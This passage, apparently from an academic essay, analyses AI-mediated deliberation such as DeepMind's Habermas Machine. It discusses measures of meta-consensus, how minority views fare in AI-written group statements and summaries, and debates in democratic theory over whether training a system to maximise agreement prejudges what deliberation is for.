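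The machine could still have determined the direction of the shift. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side of their members' opinions also moved further in that direction. They found no statistically significant link, though the estimate was positive and they could have missed a small effect. The test also measured only which way a statement leaned, so it would not detect a perfectly centred summary that gave one side's best argument and the other side's worst.

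The shifts could also reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks them. All five shifts the researchers identified were toward agreeing with the position put to participants, and an hour spent looking for agreement might strengthen this tendency. Childcare and Brexit do not fit this pattern, but everyone in the assembly deliberated, so there was no comparison group that could rule this explanation out.

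Participants' views on Brexit did not move, which suggests that the machine does not make people abandon commitments they hold as part of their identity. This should reassure those who fear manipulation. But the same result suggests that the machine has least effect on the conflicts that matter most to agonists, those between lasting political camps.

### An index that does not reward agreement

An agreement score rises whenever people end up on the same side, for whatever reason. Some deliberative democrats prefer to look for meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations matter and how they bear on the options, which doesn't require agreement on the conclusion. A tenant and a landlord reach it if they can both explain why people who care most about security favour a rent cap and people who care most about ownership oppose it.

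Niemeyer and Veri describe a way to measure this in their 2022 book chapter *Deliberative Reason Index*. Participants first rate a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements drawn from public debate on the issue. For the rent cap, the list might include "Higher rents break up communities" and "Owners should decide what they charge". They then rank a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two agree on considerations and, separately, on policies. They use Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

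The index compares these two numbers. If a pair agrees strongly on considerations, it should agree strongly on policies, and if it disagrees on one it should disagree to the same degree on the other. The smaller the gap, the better. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes the formula for a whole group in a form equivalent to this:

DRI = 1 − (2/m) × Σ |c − p|

Here c is a pair's correlation on considerations, p is its correlation on policy preferences, and the sum runs over all m pairs in the group. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap.

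Two invented groups of three show how this differs from counting agreement.

| Group | Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Tenant 1 and tenant 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Divided | Tenant 1 and landlord | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Divided | Tenant 2 and landlord | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| United | Persons 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| United | Persons 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
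| United | Persons 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

In the divided group, a landlord disagrees with both tenants about what to do, and about as much on the underlying considerations. The group's average gap is 0.1, so it scores 0.8. The members of the united group rank the policies identically but share almost no reasons. Their average gap is 0.9, so the group scores −0.8. An agreement score would rank the united group higher.

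The index can fall below −1, although Flechtner states that it runs from −1 to 1, because two correlations can differ by as much as 2. Suppose three people rank the policies identically while every pair's considerations correlate at −0.5, the lowest correlation all three pairs can share. The average gap is then 1.5 and the index is −2. The problem shrinks as groups grow, because many people cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. Twelve people with identical preferences could score no lower than about −1.2.

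The original formula in Niemeyer and Veri's chapter adjusts for group size. It measures each pair's distance from perfect consistency as |p − c|/√2, averages these distances to get D, and sets the index at (λ − 2D)/λ. Here λ is meant to be the largest average distance a group could have, which would keep the index between −1 and 1. For large groups λ is about 0.71, and the formula reduces to Flechtner's. For three people Niemeyer and Veri put λ at 0.47, so the divided group would score about 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the united group about −1.7 instead of −0.8. The united group's score falls outside the range because they treat a pair with identical considerations and unrelated preferences as the worst case, although a pair with identical considerations and opposite preferences is further from consistency.

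*deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers both the original formula and an adjusted one, which is the default. Scores from different publications may therefore not be comparable. Changes within one group are safer to interpret, because a smaller average gap always means a higher score under either formula. Most real groups score above zero in any case, far from the troublesome end of the scale.

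### What the index finds among people and among AIs

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in 16. One of the largest rises came in a minipublic, a small group of citizens convened to deliberate on a public question. Its twelve members considered the Bloomfield Track, a crude road through protected rainforest in Queensland. They largely agreed from the start that the forest and the nearby reef deserved protection, but they disagreed sharply about whether to improve the road or close it. Niemeyer and Veri attribute this disagreement to misleading claims by the rival campaigns, which had focused attention on a few symbolic arguments. During the deliberation, the index rose from about zero to 0.49. The group had initially favoured an upgrade, but by the end a strong majority favoured closing the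 road. A few members still wanted more evidence, and the others accepted this as reasonable.

The index can rise when people converge, as long as their agreement on reasons matches their agreement on conclusions. Conformity should usually lower it. If two landlords support the rent cap because everyone else does, but still believe that owners should charge what they like, their preferences match the tenants' and their considerations do not. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that people who conformed in both their preferences and their considerations would raise the score. But they reply that participants fill in the surveys privately, and that pairs who kept disagreeing also became more consistent, which conformity would not explain.

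This kind of evidence is missing from the Habermas Machine experiments. Participants rated their agreement with a single position on each question. They did not rate a list of considerations or rank a set of policies, so nobody can calculate the index from their ratings. Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" for this reason. Participants may have taken in one another's reasons, or the machine may have found a wording acceptable enough to give the appearance of common ground. The point is fair, though it applies more to the votes on statements than to the changes of position. A clever wording would explain why a landlord endorsed a statement, but would not by itself explain why he later reported more support for the cap itself.

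Flechtner's own evidence is about groups of AI agents, not people. It comes mainly from a benchmark study, *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which had 1,980 runs with five agents each, across 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents used models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice without discussing the topic, to provide a baseline. In the rest, they discussed it for two rounds between the surveys.

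On an automated measure of how well participants justify their views and engage with others, the AI groups scored 2.94 out of 4, against 2.98 for people. But the agents disagreed much less to begin with. The average distance between two members' survey answers was about 6.5 at the start, roughly a third of the 18.8 found in human assemblies. After discussion, people's answers were slightly closer together and the agents' were slightly further apart. The Deliberative Reason Index rose by 0.029 among agents whose instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation, compared with 0.099 among people, and the agents' gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The agents did best on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On more ethically contested topics, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala, their index fell.

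Some of this lack of diversity came from the study's design, since most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance only to about 9.5. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner then gave the agents personas based on real participants' survey answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index still did not improve. In human assemblies, agreement on preferences had grown more than agreement on considerations. Among these agents, only agreement on considerations grew, as if they were adjusting their reasons to suit conclusions they already held.

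In these experiments, AI agents deliberate with each other rather than mediate between people. The Habermas Machine starts from opinions written by five people, so the agents' lack of diversity is not evidence that those people's opinions lacked diversity or that the machine removed it. The findings bear more directly on proposals to let agents argue in citizens' place. An agonist could use them against such proposals without relying on a theory of conflict, because the agents hardly disagreed to begin with.

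### Why an agonist may distrust meta-consensus too

Meta-consensus seems like something Mouffe could accept. Niemeyer and colleagues say that consensus is not the ideal, and they give Northern Ireland as an example of a divided society where each side might accept the other's concerns about identity as valid without sharing them. People who do this are close to what Mouffe calls adversaries.

The first problem is that somebody has to choose the 20 to 40 considerations that participants rate. If the survey on the rent cap doesn't include the statement that nobody should profit from housing, a tenant who holds that view can only rate other people's concerns. Niemeyer and Veri themselves warn that a badly designed survey may omit pivotal considerations, and they recommend pilot tests. An agonist would say that better testing would help but would not make the list neutral, because the two sides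 also disagree about what is relevant to housing policy.

The index also treats some disagreements about priorities as failures. A tenant and a landlord might rate every statement alike, agreeing that security and ownership both matter and accepting the same facts about repairs and new building. They could still rank the policies in opposite orders, because one puts security first when the two values conflict and the other puts ownership first. If the survey does not ask which value they put first, the index records them as highly inconsistent. On Mouffe's account, they have a legitimate political disagreement that reasons cannot settle.

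Niemeyer and Veri report that before deliberation, 43 self-identified climate sceptics scored 0.39 on the index, while 59 non-sceptics scored 0.59. They see this as consistent with research that finds more motivated reasoning among committed sceptics. The index compares the members of each group only with one another, so the score does not depend on whether the sceptics are wrong about the climate, and a group with several different kinds of doubt could score lower for that reason alone. But a minister who wanted to stop arguing with the sceptics could cite the score as proof that they reason badly. That would exclude opponents as unreasonable, which is what Mouffe criticizes Rawls for doing.

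## Do minority views survive in the statements and summaries?

Critics charge that AI mediators flatten minority positions in the texts they write. Officials who read only a group statement may not know that anyone objected.

Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to how many people held them, and that the statements revised after critiques gave those opinions more weight.

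### Where a text falls between yes and no

The analysis relies on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Tessler and colleagues used a model called Sentence-T5, which turns each text into 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. For every question, they embedded one short text that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed. For the rent cap, these might be "Yes, we should cap rent increases" and "No, we should not cap rent increases". The line through the two points is the position axis.

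They then projected each opinion and each group statement onto this line, which means finding the point on the line nearest to the text. If y and n are the embeddings of the yes and no texts, the position of a text x depends only on the product

x · (y − n)

Two texts with the same product count as taking the same position. Any other differences between them, however large, go into a residual, which does not affect the calculated minority weight.

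The position scores of participants' opinions correlated at 0.64 with the participants' ratings from before deliberation. The scores therefore do reflect what people think, but they account for only about 41 percent of the variation in the ratings. Tessler and colleagues also found that 96 percent of group statements scored somewhere between the most and least favourable opinions in the group. This is a weak test of compromise, because almost any moderate text would pass in a group with opinions on both sides.

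To find out whose opinions the statements resembled, Tessler and colleagues modelled each statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores, with non-negative weights that summed to 1. The minority consisted of the members whose ratings fell on the less popular side of neutral. They fitted the weights separately for each kind of split, such as four to one or three to two, added up the minority members' weights, and averaged the totals. Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and their opinions had a total weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

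Suppose that the tenants' opinions score 0.6 on the axis and the landlords', in the minority, score −0.6. (These numbers are invented.) If the landlords' weight is w, the statement scores

0.6 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.6 − 1.2w

The statement scores 0.25 with a weight of 0.29 and 0.17 with a weight of 0.36. The critiques have moved it toward the landlords by 7 percent of the distance between the two sides, but it still leans toward the cap.

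Random error in the position scores affects the two findings differently. If the scores were pure noise, no member's opinion would predict the statement better than anyone else's, and the best-fitting weights would be equal because averaging everyone cancels the most noise. A 29 percent minority would then have a total weight of 0.29. Milder noise, if it is similar for everyone, moves the estimate part of the way toward 0.29, so it would tend to make the first statements look proportional whether or not they were. The 0.36 estimate is more robust because this kind of noise would have lowered it, so the true weight may be higher.

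Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision accommodates the objection. The rise in weight fits that account, but it would also occur if the model simply became more cautious when revising, since more cautious text moves toward the middle, which is closer to the minority. Their experiment with 245 people can distinguish these explanations because only some of the later statements drew on critiques. If the minority's objections cause the rise, it should appear only in those statements.

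### Counting a view and stating it

Two statements could both score 0.17 if one read, "The city should probably limit most rent increases, within reason," and the other read, "Most of us want a 3 percent cap. Some of us want no cap, because repair bills may rise faster than that." The embedding analysis would give the landlords the same weight in each because both lean mildly toward yes, but only the second contains the landlords' demand and their reason for it.

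Statements that take no side raise the same difficulty. In the invented example, a score of 0 corresponds to a minority weight of 0.5, which is more than the landlords' share of the group. A careful account of what divides tenants from landlords might score 0, and so might the platitude "Housing matters to everyone," though an agonist would welcome the first and object to the second.

A single axis also hides minorities within a side. The tenant who thinks nobody should profit from housing supports the rent cap, so the analysis counts her in the majority. If the machine turns her demand into a call for moderate rents, the analysis shows no minority losing weight, even though she may have been alone on the point that mattered most to her.

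The standard of fairness is also open to dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* treats weight in proportion to numbers as fair and describes the revised statements as over-weighting the minority. Proportion makes sense for things that people can divide, such as seats in a parliament or paragraphs in a report. When a statement takes a single position, proportional weighting puts it 29 percent of the way from the majority's view to the minority's, which may be a position nobody holds. The essay adds that designers could change the voting rule to amplify the minority. That might move the statement closer to the minority's view, but it would not by itself put the landlords' reasons into the text.

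More direct evidence comes from outside raters, who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators on nine qualities. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view or summarized the opinions fairly. The raters did think the machine captured the majority's perspective better than the mediators, who were ordinary participants with a little training. But these statements came from the version of the task without critiques, so the ratings do not cover the revised statements, where the minority's weight rose.

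### What became of one opinion about speed limits

Comparing a statement with the opinions that went into it is the surest way to see what it keeps and leaves out. Bakker and colleagues, who built the machine's predecessor, published an example picked at random from the statements based on three opinions about a divisive question. This one was about whether to lower the speed limit on roads.

One participant said yes, arguing that faster driving pollutes more and barely shortens journeys, and that lower limits would save fuel, keep tyre particles out of the environment and reduce deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third was mostly content with the limits and approved of the reduced ones around schools and parks.

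The system wrote that the group believed current speed limits were appropriate. It added that enforcement should be stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that people needed more education about how driving too fast affects things like fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement omits the first participant's demand and presents the group as endorsing the opposite. Two of the reasons for the demand, pollution and fuel, remain, but as reasons for education, which none of the three participants had asked for. The statement leaves out the deaths, the tyre particles, the point about journey times and the second participant's wish for lower limits in built-up areas, though it keeps the request for enforcement. Two of the three participants wanted a lower limit somewhere, but according to the statement, all three agree that the limits are right.

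This is a single example from an older system that did not ask for critiques. In the Habermas Machine, the first participant could have objected.

That safeguard works only if the dissenter uses it. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the one participant who still disagreed at the end of the session on compulsory voting had dropped out before the critiques. The full machine wrote the winning first statement, which acknowledged possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. The statement also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had brought up. The revised drafts changed only minor details.

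In both examples, the model responded to a dispute about a legal rule by suggesting a milder measure that nobody had proposed, education in one case and encouragement in the other. Two examples are too few to show that the model does this regularly, but researchers could check DeepMind's published data for more cases. Substituting a milder measure could move a statement toward the middle of the axis, which would raise the minority's measured weight even though the statement left out what the minority wanted.

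Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might present a consensus from their own system as unanimous when it misrepresents the minority, or use it to justify actions that people would otherwise reject.

### Does vague wording win opponents over?

A sceptic might suspect that the Habermas Machine gains the minority's consent by writing statements too vague to object to. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn et al., 2026) tested a version of this suspicion. Michiel Bakker, who co-wrote the paper, also led work on the Habermas Machine and its predecessor.

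They measure the ambiguity of a text by how much people disagree about what it implies in particular cases. Take the statement "Landlords deserve a fair return" and a landlord who raises the rent by 6 percent after replacing a roof. If every rater gives the same clear answer about whether the statement permits the increase, the case scores 0. If they split evenly, it scores 1. In general, when a share x of the judgments are positive, the score is

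4x(1 − x)

so a nine-to-one split scores 0.36. A rater who cannot decide counts as half a yes, which means that a statement nobody can interpret also scores 1. The ambiguity of the statement is its average score over many cases.

Dong and colleagues applied this measure to about 70 Habermas Machine statements on each of eight topics. They kept only groups that had at least one supporter and one opponent at the start. Participants were less likely to strongly agree with more ambiguous statements, and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral. The share who disagreed changed only modestly. They conclude that ambiguity dampens supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. They also examined four consultations on Polis, the platform that maps clusters of opinion, and found that ambiguous statements did not reliably attract more support from both sides.

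These results count against the idea that vagueness makes the statements acceptable to the minority, but the evidence is indirect. The ambiguity scores came from language models rather than human raters. In the one domain where Dong and colleagues compared them with scores from people, policies on speech at universities, the correlation was 0.48. The analysis of the Habermas Machine also pools all participants' ratings instead of following the initial opponents separately. The share who disagreed could therefore stay the same even if some opponents came to agree and an equal number of supporters came to disagree.

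A statement can be clear and still leave out the minority. For example, the claim that current speed limits are appropriate is easy to understand, but it doesn't represent people who disagree.

### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

Public consultations can attract far more opinions than a mediated group of five, and some organizers now use language models to summarize them. In US rulemaking, for example, agencies invite comments on proposed regulations, and those comments become part of the formal record that must support the final rule. *When Models Disagree* (2026) points out that a model's summary of the comments shapes what decision-makers think the record contains.

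Unlike the Habermas Machine, these summarizers produce an overview for someone outside the group, usually in one step. They do not predict how contributors would vote on rival drafts, and contributors get no chance to criticize the result.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) tests how well such summaries cover individual opinions. Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions on topics including tipping, refugees and health insurance. Five language models summarized samples of these opinions. A separate pool of people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well a summary reflected it, which produced 4,500 judgments. The full dataset is called DeliberationBank. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the human judgments to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents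 a given opinion, and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues gathered another 1,000 opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who said yes as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than other participants. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the smaller number of self-described minority opinions on that question, which would make them easier to overlook.

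These gaps are easier to judge on the human raters' 1-to-5 scale, where one point equals 0.125 on the model's scale. The largest gap on tariffs is about two-thirds of a point, and the gap on AI is about a sixth of a point.

People can be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so Zhu and colleagues also tried a definition that does not depend on participants' own beliefs. They embedded the opinions and classed those least like the rest as outliers. Across all ten original questions, outlying opinions scored 0.036 lower than the others on average, or a little under a third of a point on the raters' scale. Randomly chosen sets of opinions differed by only 0.001. The average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for each of the 18 models, so an organizer could not avoid it by switching among them.

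In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority was whoever took the less popular side of a question, which matches neither definition. If 200 landlords submit much the same argument against a rent cap to a consultation with 1,000 responses, they are a minority, but their opinions are not outliers, and they may believe that most of the country agrees with them. An eccentric argument in favour of the cap would be an outlier even though its author sided with the majority. The two kinds of evidence therefore cannot show whether mediated statements represent minority views better than summaries do.

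The comparison with random sets shows that the gap is not due to chance in sampling. But a summary short enough to be useful will usually resemble a typical opinion more than an unusual one, so the comparison does not show that the models are unfair. The scoring model may also exaggerate the gap. Its representativeness scores correlated with people's at 0.47 on the ten original questions, but at only 0.20 on two new ones. Unusual opinions are rare in its training data, so it may fail to detect them in a summary that covers them. Ratings from people who hold such opinions would be better evidence.

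Zhu and colleagues asked the models for an overall summary of the comments and did not ask them to include uncommon views. Their results therefore show how the models behave by default, and a more specific request might narrow the gap.

The order of the comments apparently doesn't consistently favor some opinions over others in the summaries. In a test reported in the paper's appendix, Zhu and colleagues had two models summarize the first 500 comments and then all 1,000 on each of the two questions. Neither opinions near the start nor those near the end had a consistent advantage, although the paper's introduction names order bias among the models' weaknesses.

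Human writers flatten disagreement too, so the fairest comparison for AI-written text is what people would have written. Gudiño, Yang and Helbing (2026) attempted this comparison in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. They used parliamentary records from 2003 to 2023 to build AI agents representing Swiss lawmakers. The agents within each party then deliberated, through a mediator similar to the Habermas Machine, on twelve legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. The resulting statements often covered more of the viewpoints inside a party than its official communications did, mainly in left and centre-leaning parties.

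Press releases are an easy standard to meet, since a party usually issues them to present a united front. The dissenters were also simulated, so no actual lawmaker judged whether a statement represented an objection fairly. Still, the result shows that AI-written text need not represent a narrower range of views than the political text people already read.

A single score for coverage can still hide losses like the one in the speed limit example, where the statement included the dissenter's concern about pollution but misrepresented the dissenter's position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes whose voices a summary includes from whose positions it represents faithfully. *When Models Disagree* proposes another check, in which several models interpret the same comments and analysts study where they differ. It applies this check to 1,260 comments on what shops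 must stock to accept federal food benefits. Such an audit could expose one model's idiosyncratic reading, but it would be less useful for finding omissions that all the models share. The similar gaps across 18 models suggest that some omissions are shared.

Tessler and colleagues think newer models could extend their method to hundreds of people, since a thousand opinions would now fit into a single prompt. Their evidence on minorities may not apply to groups that large. In groups of five, critiques were followed by a modest average shift toward the minority's position, but no one has measured whether the revised texts stated the minority's demands. In a group of a thousand, a landlord's critique would be one of up to a thousand that the model has to take into account, rather than one of at most five. If it made an unusual point, it would be the sort of contribution that the summaries in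 Zhu and colleagues' tests covered least well.

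## Does training for agreement prejudge what deliberation is for?

Some critics of the Habermas Machine would object to it even if its statements represented every participant perfectly. DeepMind's researchers trained it to write texts that a group will endorse, and these critics deny that deliberation exists to produce such texts. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The designers trained the system to write the statements that participants will endorse most.
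2. The procedure returns a statement every time, however divided the group is.
3. A group therefore cannot end by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable.
4. Theorists of democracy disagree about whether deliberation should end in agreement.
5. The designers have therefore taken a side in that dispute before any participant writes a word.

The first two premises describe the system accurately. Tessler and colleagues state its goal as "maximizing group approval ratings". Most rounds in their main sets of groups began with some disagreement, and the procedure produced a winning statement in those rounds as it did in the others.

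The third step needs more care, because a statement can win without the group agreeing to it. The Schulze method compares the statements only with one another, so one of the four wins even if everybody dislikes them all. The ballot has no option for rejecting every statement, and the software has no minimum level of support below which it reports that the group is still divided. If three tenants and two landlords all answered "disagree" when asked about the winner, the researchers could see the disagreement in the ratings, but the group's official output would still be a statement in its name.

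An institution can pursue agreement and still accept disagreement as a proper outcome. Courts often require juries to be unanimous, yet a jury that cannot agree tells the judge so, and the judge can declare a mistrial. Negotiators can likewise go home without a treaty. Tessler and colleagues list both jury deliberation and diplomatic negotiations among the possible uses of their system, the Habermas Machine. The argument against the system depends as much on its failure to accept disagreement as a proper outcome as on its pursuit of agreement, and a designer could correct that failure without retraining anything.

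### Agreement as a required output

The political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández gives the fullest version of the argument in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). He starts from the designers' remark that agreement is a prerequisite for acting collectively. He argues that this remark already assumes agreement is possible and desirable, and that the design then makes it necessary, because a session that produced no agreement would count as a failure. He thinks deliberation can succeed without any agreement if citizens come away with better arguments and if the public has more reason to regard the eventual decision as one it authorized.

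The designers' remark could refer to agreement on how to decide an issue or agreement on the issue itself. If a city council passes a rent cap by five votes to four, landlords will obey it. They and the tenants can act together without agreeing that the cap is right, though they do need to accept that the council may decide such things by majority vote. The designers use the Habermas Machine to seek agreement on taxes, prisons and childcare, not on a decision rule. If collective action requires only agreement on a decision rule, they need another reason for seeking agreement on the issues themselves.

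It is reasonable to want agreement when it is available, because a policy with broad support is harder to reverse and cheaper to enforce, and people may prefer to live under rules they endorse. But these reasons do not show that a group has failed if it does not reach agreement.

Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of neglecting fallibility, the requirement that every outcome remain open to political challenge. He says they present the final agreement as something that "emerges" from a completed process, which makes a political choice sound like a discovery. The article does describe shared perspectives as emerging, but it also says that group statements can inform later proposals and that any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process. The software also allows a group to take up the same question again. The charge would fit a council that adopted the machine's statement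 and treated the matter as settled. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that he has studied the published design and not the tool in use.

### What Habermas asked of people who argue

The designers named their system after Habermas because, in their words, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions. If he did propose this, the system's objective of agreement at least has a basis in a respected theory.

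A post on a blog about Habermas and Rawls, *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), denies that the claim appears in any of Habermas's works. It cites his later books for the view that citizens must often resolve conflicts of interest or value by compromise or majority vote, and that some conflicts have no solution acceptable to everyone. It adds that the designers are wrong about where agreement happens. In those books, political agreements are reached in institutions such as parliament, while dissent continues in the public sphere outside them.

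The post is right about politics but exaggerates the designers' mistake. The passage it quotes from *The Theory of Communicative Action*, the book the designers cite, comes fairly close to what they say. Habermas writes that people who argue about whether a norm is right have to suppose that they could in principle reach a rationally motivated agreement, "if only the argumentation could be conducted openly enough and continued long enough". The designers treat this supposition as a prediction. A tenant who argues that the rent cap is just must assume that a landlord could come to agree, but she need not expect him to do so by the end of the hearing.

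According to Palomo Hernández, the political theorist Patchen Markell argued in a 1997 article, *Contesting Consensus*, that Habermas makes a strong demand about how people argue but only a weak claim about whether they will agree. Habermas contrasts communicative action, in which people try to convince one another and are open to being convinced, with strategic action, in which they only want to get their way. A landlord who says that repair bills are rising by 5 percent a year, but would drop the point if shown that they were not, is oriented towards agreement in Habermas's sense, even if nobody ever changes his mind. A landlord who makes the same speech to delay a vote is acting strategically. On Markell's reading, Habermas needs people to be able to contest any agreement, including one about the rules of debate. Palomo Hernández finds support for this in a 2022 article in which Habermas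 describes consensus as unattainable and says that deliberation gives its results only a presumption of rationality.

Other scholars think this reading is too generous to Habermas. In *Between Consensus and Conflict*, Robert W. T. Martin argues that the emphasis on consensus is Habermas's own, not a careless misreading. He traces it to Habermas's early historical work on the public sphere, which he thinks marginalized dissent in a way Habermas never really corrected.

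This dispute affects whether the machine deserves its name, but the argument from the objective holds either way. If Markell is right, the designers added an agreed text, which Habermas never required, and left out the exchange of reasons that he did require. If Martin is right, they inherited a preference for consensus that agonists had already criticized in Habermas. Markell's reading would not satisfy Mouffe either, because she thinks that asking everyone to be open to the better argument already favours those whose way of arguing sets the standard.

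### What does an endorsement mean?

Even critics who want agreement may question the kind that AI produces. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees difficulties in using it to generate consensus, concerning the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, relates Volpe's argument to communicative autonomy, which people lack if they cannot contest how others represent their views.

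Habermas's distinction between mere agreement and rational consensus illustrates the first difficulty. One landlord may rank a statement first because its argument about security persuaded him, and another because it contains nothing he thinks worth disputing. Both rankings train the reward model in the same way, so it can become very good at predicting endorsement without any information about whether reasons produced it. The designers also asked participants to rate the quality of each argument regardless of their own opinion, and used those ratings as a secondary signal in training the reward model. This gives some weight to good argument, but a landlord can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

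Inclusivity raises a different problem. In Habermas's moral theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discourse. If five people endorse a rent cap, their endorsement doesn't show whether a subtenant who was not invited could agree to it. Tessler and colleagues say that organizers must recruit a balanced and diverse group, as they did for their virtual assembly. A representative sample makes it more likely that someone will speak for the subtenant, but it cannot agree on the subtenant's behalf, and training cannot enable a system to get that agreement from people who never took part.

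In *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM, 2024), philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that participants who think AI-written statements are more neutral than human ones may be less inclined to examine their content. They could then treat the system as a solution to their disagreement, which would make it a "consensus machine".

Sætra's worry that people may defer without feeling any pressure is a claim about psychology, and there is little evidence for it. The closest finding is that outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than human mediators' to express the writer's personal opinion, though they did not find them significantly fairer. The procedure also asks every participant for a critique, which counts against the idea that it discourages criticism. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that participants almost never felt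 unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome. This only partly answers Sætra's worry, because people who defer without feeling pressure would not report any.

The designers fear the opposite reaction, algorithmic aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm's results even when they are better than a person's. Their 2026 essay recommends countering it by explaining how the system works and emphasizing that it accords with democratic principles. If Sætra is right, some of that emphasis would make people less likely to object to the AI's statements. He suggests finding out whether people judge a statement differently when they believe a machine wrote it. Researchers could give two sets of groups the same text, attribute it to a human mediator in one set and to an AI in the other, and compare the objections people write. Fewer or weaker objections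 to the AI's version would support Sætra.

Sætra also complains that the experiments did not measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed. Agonists have particular reason to want that measurement, because they think democratic politics has to turn enemies into adversaries. By that standard, a hearing on the rent cap succeeds when a landlord leaves it thinking that the tenants are wrong but entitled to fight for their view. The final group statement does not show whether this has happened. Participants often said that they had learned about other viewpoints, which is a start, but people can understand a view and still despise those who hold it.

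### "Settled disagreement"

Tessler and colleagues anticipate the objection that agreement may be the wrong goal. They reply that a group statement need not express a single view and can reflect a wide range of opinions. People may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without fully sharing its view, in a kind of "settled disagreement". They add that several views may persist after deliberation, citing Mouffe and Ian Shapiro, a political scientist who thinks that deliberation gets in the way of competition between parties.

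The 2026 essay develops the reply using an idea from linguistics, that common ground does not require shared belief. A landlord, for example, can let the hearing proceed on the city's estimate of repair costs while privately thinking it too low. On this account, common ground can be a statement of shared values that begins "We believe", but it can also be a statement like "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. The essay also stresses that the system is meant to produce proposals rather than binding policy, and that participants can criticize, revise and finally approve or reject them.

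The rating scale complicates part of this argument. Tessler and colleagues measured endorsement by asking participants, "do you personally agree with this statement?" They also had them rank the statements by how far they agreed with them. A landlord who accepts a statement as a fair result but does not share its view should answer no. So the system learned from data about personal agreement, which is not the same as acceptance for the purposes of discussion. Some participants may have said yes because the process seemed fair, but the ratings don't show how many. Researchers could find out by asking a separate question, such as "Do you accept this as a fair basis for the next meeting?"

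Palomo Hernández points out that DeepMind's researchers spoke of consensus in 2022 and called it a key pillar of the democratic process, but had moved to agreement and common ground by 2024. This change of vocabulary matters less than it might seem. Common ground in the linguists' sense is a more modest goal than consensus, but a system that learns from people's personal agreement is still pursuing consensus.

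The suggestion that a statement may describe a disagreement is much more convincing. A landlord and a tenant can both personally agree that "we are divided over whether owners should set their own rents", because it is true. Such a statement needs no special kind of endorsement, and the architecture allows it, because the language model can write it, the reward model can score it, and the participants can vote for it. Palomo Hernández is therefore wrong to say that the design excludes a finding that positions are irreconcilable, since a group could adopt that finding unanimously.

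Mouffe could accept much of this. The essay cites her when it proposes to highlight "legitimate areas of difference that the group collectively recognizes", which is close to her conflictual consensus. But its aim is to economize on disagreement, a phrase it borrows from the deliberative democrats Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. The group would set aside what it agrees on and have less left to settle. Mouffe has little interest in that. She would want parties to campaign on the remaining disagreement, and the losers to be free to raise it again.

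### Would a statement of disagreement win?

The system could return such a statement, but it might not. The essay describes the statements from the 2024 experiments as the "We believe" kind, and offers the other kind as something the approach could produce.

Training affects both whether a statement of disagreement is drafted and whether it is selected. If few of the highly rated statements in its training data named an unresolved conflict, the generative model will seldom draft one that does. The reward model then favours the drafts with the strongest predicted agreement. A tenant may agree that the group is divided, but agree more strongly with a call for the cap she wants. If three people in a group of five feel that way, the call for the cap beats the account of the dispute, as it did in the invented ratings used earlier to compare voting rules. A statement of disagreement should do better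 where neither side has a majority, because neither then has enough votes to get its own statement selected.

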